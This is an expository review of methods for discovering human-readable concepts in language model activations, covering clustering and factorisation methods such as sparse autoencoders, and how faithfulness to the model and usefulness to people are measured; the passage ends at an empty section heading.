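# Finding human-readable concepts in language model activations: faithfulness to the model and usefulness to people

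## What a concept is here, and the two standards it has to meet

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of methods for looking inside a trained language model. A researcher records the numbers that the model computes in its hidden layers, searches them for recurring patterns without a list of what to find, and tries to name each pattern, for example "surgery" or "negative review". People want these named patterns for practical reasons, such as spotting a bias before a model goes into use or deciding how much to rely on a prediction. The patterns therefore have to meet two standards. They should reflect what the model computes (faithfulness), and people should be able to understand and use them (usability).

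### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind modern language models, each layer consists mainly of an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The vector that a layer computes for a token is that token's activation at that layer.

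Activations are worth searching because they depend on context. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) examined a twelve-layer version of BERT, an early and much-studied language model. They found that the activations of decimal numbers fell into two neighbouring groups, one for percentages and one for sums of money. The model computes different vectors for the "9.6" in "9.6%" and the "9.6" in "9.6 billion Euros", even though the strings are identical.

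Much of the research on text concerns classifiers, models that assign a text to one of several classes. Suppose a classifier f reads a short biography x and outputs an occupation. Cut it at one of its layers and it becomes two functions in sequence:

f(x) = g(h(x))

The function h is everything up to the cut, and its output a = h(x) is the activation. The function g is everything after the cut, and it turns a into the output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cuts its classifiers at the penultimate layer. For DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the activation is then a single vector, which the model computes at a special token that represents the whole text. A method that searches activations works on the output of h, but whether the model uses what the method finds depends on g.

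### Clusters and directions

A concept is a unit in a language model's activations that may correspond to an idea a person can name. One such unit is a cluster, a group of activations that lie close together. Dalvi and colleagues define a concept loosely as a meaningful group of words, such as the names of ice-hockey teams or words that begin with "anti". They treated BERT's clusters as candidates until a human annotator could say what the words had in common. Their three annotators inspected 279 clusters and could not identify a meaning for 36 of them, though Dalvi and colleagues allow that BERT may group words by a relation people can't grasp. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) extends the idea to classifiers by treating the token that represents the whole text as another "word", so that a cluster can group entire texts.

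The other form is a direction in activation space. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept as a "virtual neuron", a function that takes an activation and returns one number, which is positive when the concept is active. In the simplest case the function is a weighted sum, s(a) = v·a, and the weight vector v is the concept's direction. A text belongs to only one cluster but can score high on several directions at once.

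*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that one equation covers both forms of concept, clusters and directions. The activations of many inputs are the rows of a matrix A, and the task is to find two smaller matrices U and V such that A ≈ UVᵀ. The columns of V are the concepts, which together form a dictionary, and each row of U records how much of each concept goes into one input. If every row of U must contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the result is a clustering, while looser constraints give directions.

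The individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, already provide a set of directions, but they make poor concepts because a single neuron often responds to a range of unrelated inputs. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which the model represents a vast number of concepts by encoding each one as a combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for other directions.

### With and without labelled examples

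Unsupervised methods let the activations determine the concepts, while supervised methods start from a concept that a person has chosen and illustrated with examples. One of the best-known supervised methods is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested on image models. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the direction for "striped". The analyst then computes, for each zebra picture, whether a tiny step along that direction would raise the network's zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which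 it would. A random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Concept bottleneck models build the concepts in from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict human-annotated concepts first, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, they used ten clinical findings as concepts, including bone spurs and narrowed joint space. A radiologist who disagrees with the network about a bone spur can correct that value and see whether the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

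Supervised methods give every concept a name, but people have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Dalvi and colleagues compared 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer with standard linguistic categories, counting a match when 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, letter case matched 23%, and no other scheme matched more than about 10%. A study limited to those categories would have missed much of what the clustering found. A chosen concept may also be barely present in the model. When Koh and colleagues tried to predict clinical findings from the activations of an ordinary network trained only to grade x-rays, the error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models.

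Unsupervised discovery avoids both problems, but many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. Small changes in the training of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, can produce a very different set of concepts. They also cite evidence that random dictionaries may reach similar scores on automatic tests of interpretability. Discovered concepts therefore need checking even if they look sensible.

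The whole job has four steps:

1. Extraction produces a set of concepts from a collection of activations.
2. Labelling puts each concept into a form that a person can read, for instance the words that activate it most.
3. Importance scoring gives each concept a number for how much it contributes to a given output.
4. Evaluation measures how good the result is.

It helps to distinguish extracting a concept from describing it in words. In an illustration by Poché and colleagues, a classifier reads "Dr. Smith performed great heart surgeries" and outputs "surgeon". One extraction method gives a concept whose top words include surgery, operation and scalpel. Another gives one with globalization, appellate, less, examines and journalism. In the second case, the extraction may be at fault, or the five words may fail to convey what the direction means. Only testing the two steps separately could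 show which.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the vocabulary for judging explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The two are independent in principle. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct.

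The distinction matters in practice. A judge might receive a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The judge would have no reason to doubt such an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two conclusions about measurement. First, human raters cannot assess faithfulness. A person able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so raters' approval measures plausibility. For concepts, the test has to use the model itself. In ablation, for example, researchers remove a concept from the activation and measure how the output changes. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information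 by definition, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

### Readability, usefulness and simulatability

Plausibility is a slightly awkward standard for concepts, because a label such as "surgery" is not an argument. It helps to split the human standard into readability, which is how easily a person can say what a concept stands for, and usefulness, which is how much the concepts improve a person's performance on a task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly separates whether an explanation seems understandable from whether it helps people achieve their goals.

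A common choice of task is predicting the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They test this in two ways. In forward simulation the person predicts the model's output for a new input; in counterfactual simulation the person sees an input with its output and predicts what the model will do with an edited version. By extension, the simulatability of an explanation is the accuracy that readers reach with its help. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turn this into a score for usefulness. Two groups study the same examples with the model's predictions, but only one group sees explanations. Both then predict the model on new inputs, with no explanations in view:

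usefulness = (accuracy after studying with explanations) / (accuracy after studying without)

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The target is always the model's output, right or wrong.

Colin and colleagues withhold the explanations during the test, which prevents the explanations from giving away whether the model is right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking explanations and perform better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Even when explanations are withheld, a reader who predicts well has only learned a rule that agrees with the model's outputs, which may not be the rule the model computes.

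An explanation can also be readable without being useful. In experiments on movie reviews and income records, Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour, and found no sign that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation. An explanation that combined four methods was among the best rated, yet it raised accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points on text and 0.3 on tabular data. The margins of error were around ten points either way, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit, but the ratings were no substitute for the simulation test.

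When a readable concept doesn't help people predict a model's output, it is often because the concept applies to several possible outputs. In a sample explanation that Poché and colleagues sketch for three occupations, "healthcare" is an important concept for nurse, physician and surgeon, so it doesn't help a reader guess which of the three the classifier will choose. "Surgery" is a useful clue because it appears only for surgeon. Readability ratings may also be too generous. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a person can call a label reasonable without checking whether they would have arrived at it independently.

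### How the standards could conflict

Colin and colleagues describe two extremes of explanation. Giving someone all of a classifier's parameters is entirely faithful but impossible to understand, while an oversimplified explanation is easy to understand but may mislead.

The first extreme is to treat every neuron as a concept. This keeps all the information in the activation, which consists of the neurons' values, but it tells a reader almost nothing. Researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

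The second extreme is a clear topic label for something the model never uses. Suppose a direction separates biographies that mention a university from those that do not, and everyone who sees the examples agrees on the label "university". The label describes the texts correctly. Suppose also that the activation has 768 numbers and that g is a single linear layer that computes scores for ten occupations, each a weighted sum of those numbers. The scores depend on at most ten independent directions, so the activation can vary along at least 758 others without changing any score. If "university" is one of those others, people can easily interpret it, but it has no effect on the output. Real classifiers are probably less extreme, because training tends to arrange the last layers by class, as Fel and colleagues note, but this does not guarantee that a classifier uses any particular concept.

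Such constructions prove that the two standards can conflict, but whether they do so among concepts that someone would seriously consider using is an empirical question. Colin and colleagues expected a trade-off, with the most useful explanations somewhere in the middle. In their experiments with 1,150 participants, none of the faithfulness metrics appeared to predict which explanations would help. This result shows no clear relation between the standards, rather than a conflict, and it concerns heat maps over images. Answering the question for concepts in text requires studies that score the same concepts on both standards.

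### Kinds of user

A concept's usability also depends on who reads it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes the people around a machine-learning system by what they know (about machine learning, the subject of the data or the surrounding setting) and what they need (from long-term goals to immediate tasks). Four kinds of user are especially relevant to concept explanations.

A model developer looks for faults to repair, and can work with a long list of concepts and rough labels. An auditor usually has the narrower task of checking whether the model relies on something it should not, so faithfulness comes first. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT groups personal names by demographic origin even when the sentence contains no hint of it, and they remark that a loan prediction system should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. The cluster shows that BERT's activations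 contain this information, but an auditor would still have to establish that a given loan model uses it.

A domain expert, such as the radiologist with the knee x-rays, knows the subject better than the model's developers and wants concepts in the profession's terms. A person affected by a decision, such as the loan applicant or the defendant, may know nothing about machine learning and needs a few concepts in ordinary words. That person usually has no access to the model either, so they have to trust that the explanation is faithful to it.

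## Extracting concepts by clustering activations

The most direct way to extract concepts is to group tokens whose activations lie close together and treat each group as a candidate concept. Several later studies follow the method of Dalvi and colleagues' study of BERT, changing only one or two steps. Most of the results below concern BERT and other models from before 2021, but researchers still apply the method to newer models.

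### From a corpus to a tree of clusters

Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences, about 5 million tokens, at random from a 359-million-token collection of 2018 news text. They reduced the tokens to about 210,000 by dropping function words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. They then ran the sentences through BERT and recorded the activation of each remaining word at every layer, averaging the vectors of the pieces when BERT split a word. This gave about 210,000 vectors of 768 numbers for each layer.

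They clustered each layer separately with agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which builds groups from the bottom up:

1. Put every token in a cluster of its own.
2. For each pair of clusters, compute how much the total spread within clusters would grow if the two merged.
3. Merge the pair with the smallest increase.
4. Repeat the last two steps until K clusters remain.

Spread here means the sum of squared distances between each vector and the mean of its cluster. This merging rule is known as Ward's criterion. If clusters A and B contain n_A and n_B tokens and have means μ_A and μ_B, merging them adds

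Δ(A, B) = [n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)] · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Merging two single tokens at a squared distance of 1 increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.5, while merging two clusters of 100 tokens whose means are equally far apart increases it by 50. The rule therefore tends to merge small clusters into others before it joins large ones together.

The merges form a tree with the tokens as its leaves. Cutting the tree after N − K merges gives K clusters, so grouping 210,000 tokens into 1,000 clusters takes 209,000 merges. The tree also shows which clusters are siblings, meaning that they share a parent. BERT's two clusters of decimal numbers, one of percentages and one of sums of money, were siblings.

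### What the annotators could name

Labelling by hand is laborious, so the annotators labelled only a random 279 of the last layer's 1,000 clusters. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, in which more frequent words appeared larger, along with the sentences containing those words. They judged whether the cluster was meaningful and whether it would still be meaningful if combined with its sibling. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones combine into a cluster of rock bands. The annotators gave each meaningful cluster one or more labels that run from general to specific, such as "semantic: entertainment: sport: ice hockey".

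After disagreements were settled, 87.1% of the clusters counted as meaningful, as did 142 of the 187 combinations with a sibling (75.9%). Agreement on the two questions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, these figures compare each annotator with the final answers, which the annotators had helped to produce, so two annotators probably agreed with each other somewhat less. The test was also lenient, because any shared meaning, grammar or spelling was enough to pass, as with a group of adverbs ending in "ly".

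The clusters yielded 174 distinct labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. Some labels, such as *Game of Thrones* characters and land animals as distinct from sea animals, were much finer than a linguist's usual categories.

Dalvi and colleagues also released the BERT ConceptNet dataset, with the same 174 labels and 997,195 labelled tokens. They labelled these tokens automatically, by training a logistic regression classifier to predict a token's cluster from its activation and applying it to 2 million unused sentences. The classifier's precision on held-out data was 75%, so they kept only predictions with a probability of at least 0.97. The labels are therefore high-confidence predictions that extend a small amount of human work. There is some doubt about who did that work, because the original study mentions three annotators, whereas *ConceptX*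 (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023), which describes the annotation software, mentions six linguists.

### Matching clusters to existing categories

Dalvi and colleagues compared layers without more hand labelling by repeating their automatic check against existing linguistic schemes, with the same 90% threshold, at every layer. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues turned this check into a general framework, also called ConceptX, and applied it to seven models. Their schemes, or ontologies, include shared letter strings, capitalisation, parts of speech, grammatical phrases, WordNet (a database that groups words by meaning) and LIWC (word lists for psychological categories). Alam and colleagues' software shows the matches to annotators as suggested labels, so that they can focus on the clusters that match no scheme.

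Clusters of words that share a string of letters dominated BERT's lowest layers and became rarer with depth. Dalvi and colleagues attributed these clusters to the way BERT splits words into pieces. Clusters that matched parts of speech and grammatical categories were scarce in the lowest layers and most common in the middle and upper layers. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared mainly in the last layers, which was surprising because BERT receives each token's position as part of its input. Sajjad and colleagues found broadly the same progression in the other models except ALBERT, whose layers all share the same parameters and differed much less from one another.

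Matches with WordNet and LIWC, by contrast, fell towards the upper layers. Much of the decline is due to the ontologies. Sajjad and colleagues point out that both assign categories to words regardless of context, so they fit best in layers where BERT has not yet added context. The upper layers still seem to capture word meaning, since when people labelled the last layer directly, nearly nine in ten of their labels were semantic.

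### Layer, unit, number of clusters and distance

The right layer to cluster depends on what the clusters are for. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports results for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It counts a cluster as mixed if neither class accounts for 90% of its tokens. Of 400 clusters, 355 were mixed at the bottom layer and 20 at the top. The last layer is therefore the natural place to look for the reasons behind a prediction, but its clusters may do little more than separate positive from negative. A researcher interested in topics or grammar will usually find more variety in lower layers.

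It also matters whether the clusters contain words, phrases or whole texts. Clusters of words are easy to display as lists. Clusters of whole texts are closer to a text classifier's decisions, but a reader has to work out what the texts have in common. Phrases fall between the two, and phrases such as "more than makes up for it" in an otherwise critical review can carry information that single words lack.

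Standard methods did not give a usable number of clusters, K. The elbow method plots the spread within clusters against K and looks for a bend in the curve. Sajjad and colleagues found no bend, because the spread kept falling as the clusters became tiny. The silhouette method compares each token's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It gave K = 10, which is far too coarse. The researchers tried values from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 as a compromise. The trends across layers looked much the same with 600, so those findings do not depend on K, although the contents and labels of individual clusters do.

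Ward's criterion uses squared Euclidean distance, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction, whereas cosine distance depends only on direction. One can also change how distances between groups are measured, for example by averaging the distances between their members. Dalvi and colleagues warn that each alternative makes its own assumptions about the shape of the space and the noise in it. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which clusters the activations of a robot-control model, uses the averaging rule and concludes that no single distance measure suits every layer.

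### The cost of comparing every pair, and two cheaper algorithms

Hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of tokens. For 200,000 tokens there are 200,000 × 199,999 / 2 pairs, or about 20 billion, and at 8 bytes each the distances take up about 160 GB. Dalvi and colleagues put the total memory needed at about 400 GB, which includes the algorithm's working space. Memory grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the distances for 906,000 tokens would take up about 3.3 TB. Dalvi and colleagues therefore discarded all but about 4% of the tokens in their sample.

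*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) tests two ways around the problem. One, the Leaders algorithm, shrinks the data before hierarchical clustering. It goes through the tokens once, in arbitrary order, and assigns each token to an earlier token, called a leader, that lies within a chosen distance. A token with no leader that close becomes a leader itself. The method then averages each group and applies hierarchical clustering to the averages. The result depends on the order of the tokens and the chosen distance.

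K-means starts with K provisional centres, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens and repeats until the centres stop moving. It can settle on a poor solution, so Hawasly and colleagues ran it from ten starting points. Because K-means computes distances from tokens to centres rather than between pairs of tokens, its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For 906,000 tokens, 768 dimensions and 600 clusters, the vectors and their distances to the centres take up about 10 GB.

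To compare the algorithms, Hawasly and colleagues needed something like an answer key. They fine-tuned BERT to assign linguistic tags, on the grounds that fine-tuning arranges the upper layers around the tags, and scored how well the clusters recovered them. A cluster matches a tag if at least 95% of its words carry that tag. The score is the average of two proportions:

score = ½ · alignment + ½ · coverage

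Alignment is the share of clusters that match some tag, and coverage is the share of tags that at least one cluster matches. A method whose 600 clusters all matched the noun tag would have perfect alignment but low coverage. Hawasly and colleagues ignored clusters with five or fewer distinct words. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. "Sample" means the 222,000 to 245,000 tokens that hierarchical clustering could handle, and "all" means the full sets of roughly 800,000 to 920,000 tokens.

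| Tags | Algorithm | Data | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Hierarchical | Sample | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| | K-means | Sample | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| | Leaders | All | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| | K-means | All | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| Grammatical (CCG) | Hierarchical | Sample | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| | K-means | Sample | 70.5% | 23.6% |
| | Leaders | All | 73.5% | 25.5% |
| | K-means | All | 76.8% | 25.9% |
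| Semantic | Hierarchical | Sample | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| | K-means | Sample | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| | Leaders | All | 58.2% | 61.2% |
| | K-means | All | 68.0% | 67.2% |

K-means did at least as well as hierarchical clustering on identical data, so its advantage does not come only from using more tokens. Both algorithms try to reduce the spread within clusters, but K-means may do better because it can keep reassigning tokens, while hierarchical clustering can never undo a merge. More data improved the results further. On parts of speech, K-means ran faster and used 13.6 GB for the full data, while hierarchical clustering used 450 GB for the sample. Coverage of the grammatical tags is low partly because the full scheme has 1,272 tags, and 600 clusters cannot match even half of them.

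Leaders, however, aligned better than K-means with grammatical tags in the two layers below the last, and the two methods were nearly level on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. K-means works best when clusters are roughly spherical. Dalvi and colleagues had already found that assigning new tokens to the nearest cluster centre worked badly for their hierarchical clusters, because many were irregular in shape. When K-means splits such a cluster into rounder pieces, a score based on broad tags may not show what is lost. K-means also produces no tree, so researchers need another way to find out which concepts belong together.

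K-means has low computing requirements, which made it practical to use on larger models. Hawasly and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. At layer 20, 27.5% of clusters matched a part of speech and coverage was 55.6%. When they removed rare words and words that occurred more than 1,000 times, which halved the data, the share of matching clusters fell to 22.2% and coverage fell to 28.9%. Coverage probably fell partly because the most frequent words include most determiners and prepositions, so removing them leaves whole categories nearly empty.

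K-means has since become a common choice. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), for instance, applies it to every layer of models trained on program code. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), Yu, Garg and colleagues instead learn a list of vectors, called a codebook, and use a small network to assign each activation to them.

### Using clusters to explain one prediction

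A catalogue of 1,000 clusters describes a model in general but does not explain why it called a particular review negative. LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), the method introduced in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, connects the two in four steps:

1. It clusters activations from the training data with the hierarchical method, both for words and for whole texts.
2. For a new input, it scores how much each token contributes to the prediction and keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total. The scoring method, integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one.
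3. A logistic regression classifier assigns each selected token to one of the clusters, based on its activation.
4. A language model receives the input and the cluster's contents, and describes in a sentence or two what they have in common.

Clusters can provide information that highlighted words alone do not. In one example, a classifier labelled a harmless comment containing religious and cultural terms as toxic, and LACOAT selected a cluster full of insults. LACOAT's developers suggest that the classifier had learned to associate religion with toxicity. The cluster makes this a reasonable hypothesis, which someone could test by changing the religious terms and rerunning the classifier.

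The third step can introduce errors. The developers held back 10% of the clustered tokens and checked how often the logistic regression put them in the right cluster. In the sentiment version of BERT, it was right every time at the bottom layer but only 68% of the time at the top. The right cluster was among the top layer's five highest-ranked candidates 94% of the time, which is consistent with the developers' explanation that last-layer activations are close together. Choosing a neighbouring cluster may do little harm if its meaning is similar, but the reader can't tell when this has happened.

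### What agreement with an ontology shows

Measuring agreement with an ontology takes little compute and lets researchers compare thousands of clusters, but it favours concepts that people already have. In the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues examined, between 27.6% and 56.4% of clusters matched no category in any of the ontologies used. Many of these clusters were still meaningful. One grouped countries with their adjectives, and another contained different forms of verbs about thinking. People would recognise both immediately, but neither corresponds to a single category in the ontologies.

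The result also depends heavily on how finely the ontology divides language. When Sajjad and colleagues merged detailed part-of-speech tags into broad ones, so that all verb forms counted as verbs, the share of the same BERT clusters that matched a part of speech rose from 13% to 42%. Very small clusters also match too easily. In an example from Sajjad and colleagues, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a perfect match for adjectives. A method can therefore raise its alignment by producing more and smaller clusters, unless researchers exclude very small ones, as Hawasly and colleagues did.

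A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the clusters are more meaningful, either. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, had the highest overall match at 72.4%, compared with 47.2% for BERT. Much of the difference came from clusters of words that share a letter string, because multilingual models split words into smaller pieces. XLNet had the lowest match at 43.6%, even though it outperformed BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

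Agreement with an ontology does not show that the model uses a concept. The score compares the activations h(x) with linguists' categories, so it would stay the same if we replaced g, the part of the model after the cut, with a function that ignored its input.

Matching clusters to the task's own labels ties them more closely to the model's output, but it still doesn't show that the model uses them to produce that output. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) marks a cluster as positive when nearly all of its words occur only in positively labelled sentences. A cluster of names of well-liked actors could pass this test because their films received good reviews, even if the classifier doesn't use the names.

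## Extracting concepts by factorising activations

Factorisation describes each activation as a mixture of concepts, with some amount of each. A restaurant review that discusses both the food and the service can therefore be described by both concepts, whereas clustering would assign it to a single group. Factorisation methods include long-established statistical techniques and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers now train on large language models.

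### One equation with different constraints

Factorisation methods start from the equation that Fel and colleagues used to cover both clusters and directions, written here with different letters:

A ≈ ZD

The rows of A are the texts' activations, and the rows of the dictionary D are the concept directions. The codes in Z record how much of each concept each text contains.

A good approximation does not determine the concepts. If there are c concepts, then for any invertible c × c matrix R,

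ZD = (ZR⁻¹)(RD)

so every solution has infinitely many alternatives that reconstruct the activations equally well from different directions. Each method therefore adds constraints of its own, as Rocchi and colleagues show for several families of methods. The table gives the main ones for text.

| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | A single 1 for each text, otherwise zeros | None |
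| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Uncentred codes may be positive or negative | Perpendicular directions of length 1 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | As for SVD, after subtracting the average activation | As for SVD |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Statistically independent, positive or negative | Linearly independent directions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers | No negative numbers |
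| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Mostly zeros, usually no negative numbers, computed by an encoder | Usually more directions than the activation has numbers |

SVD picks the direction that accounts for the most of the activations, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. ICA assumes that the amount of one concept in a text gives no information about the amount of another. NMF can add concepts together but not subtract them.

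### The same data, two sets of concepts

A small example shows how much the constraints matter. Three restaurant reviews, one about food, one about service and one about both, have activations of two numbers each. NMF can use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while SVD uses (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

| Review | Activation | NMF codes | SVD codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (√2, √2) |
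| Service | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (√2, −√2) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) |

Both methods rebuild the data exactly. For example, SVD rebuilds the service review as √2 · (1, 1)/√2 − √2 · (1, −1)/√2 = (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2).

The NMF concepts are easy to name, since one is food and the other is service. The first SVD concept has the same code in every review, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second has food at its positive end and service at its negative end. Someone who saw only the reviews with the highest codes would call it "food" and miss that it also represents service. The third review discusses both topics, but a reader could take its code of 0 to mean that it discusses neither. Two factorisations can therefore reconstruct the activations equally well and still differ in how easy their concepts are to read.

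The example also contradicts a remark by Rocchi and colleagues that the codes are nonnegative in all the methods they compare. One of those methods requires only that the directions be perpendicular, so its codes can be negative, like the −√2 above.

The less readable concept may be the more faithful one. If the rest of the model computes its output as the first number minus the second, the second SVD concept alone determines the output, but a reader of the NMF concepts has to compare two codes. Finding out which kind of concept helps people more requires testing how well they predict a model's behaviour with each.

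### COCKATIEL, a method for text classifiers

In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) built a complete explanation method around NMF. The method factorises a classifier's activations at a layer close to the output. NMF needs activations without negative numbers, so they added a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the part of RoBERTa that makes the classification. The method can explain an existing classifier without retraining only if the classifier already has such a layer.

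The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts that the classifier assigns to one class and divide them into excerpts, which can be whole texts, sentences or clauses. Jourdan and colleagues consider one or two words too little to convey a concept.
2. Compute the excerpts' activations and factorise them with NMF into, for example, 20 concepts.
3. Score how important each concept is to the classifier's output.
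4. Remove one word or clause at a time from a text and measure how much each concept's code changes. The words that change it most illustrate the concept.

A person then names the concept from the highlighted words. For film reviews that the classifier labelled negative, the names included "boring/stupid movie". Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that different people may choose different names.

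The importance score in the third step is the total Sobol index. The method multiplies each concept's codes by random factors, called masks, rebuilds the activations from the altered codes and passes them through the rest of the classifier. For concept i, with output Y,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is how much the output varies, on average, when only concept i's mask changes. Suppose the output is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are independent masks with equal variance. The first concept contributes nine times as much variance as the second, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. A concept that never affects the output scores 0, however clear its label. If two concepts matter only in combination, both score above 0. The index leaves out anything that NMF failed to reconstruct, because the classifier receives activations rebuilt from the concepts.

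To check the ranking, Jourdan and colleagues removed concepts one by one from film reviews and tracked the classifier's output. Removing the most important concepts first reduced the output faster than removing concepts in random order, and much faster than starting with the least important.

Jourdan and colleagues compared their concepts with human judgement without involving readers, using 994 beer reviews in which people had already marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The classifier had been trained only to predict whether a beer's overall score was above 3 out of 5. For each aspect, they looked for the concept that best located the marked passages, as measured by the F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of the selected text that people had marked) and recall (the share of the marked text that the concept selected).

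With 20 concepts, the F1 score was 69.4 for appearance but only 32.4 for palate. The average was 47.0, compared with 40.9 for ConRAT, the best competing method, which trains its own model. The advantage came from higher recall (58.4% against 39.7%), as precision was slightly lower (40.6% against 43.8%). These scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best concept for each aspect using the same reviews they reported results on. A good score also shows only that some concept matches people's idea of "appearance", and a reader might not recognise it. Jourdan and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their concepts help people predict the classifier's output.

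### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns a dictionary together with a rule for computing the codes. The rule is the encoder, which turns an activation a into codes z, and the decoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Dᵀz + b′

W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and b′ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these and the dictionary D to minimise

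L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the codes, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer concepts active. Training keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The TopK variant replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the k largest codes and setting the rest to zero. If the encoder computes (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.4) and k = 2, the codes become (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0). BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of tokens as a whole, so some tokens can use more concepts than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each concept and sets codes below it to zero.

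The encoder makes SAEs practical at scale. NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for every new text, whereas an SAE needs one matrix multiplication and a simple function. However, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that such a simple encoder may be unable to find the best sparse codes even when the dictionary is good.

### Sparsity, dictionary size and reconstruction

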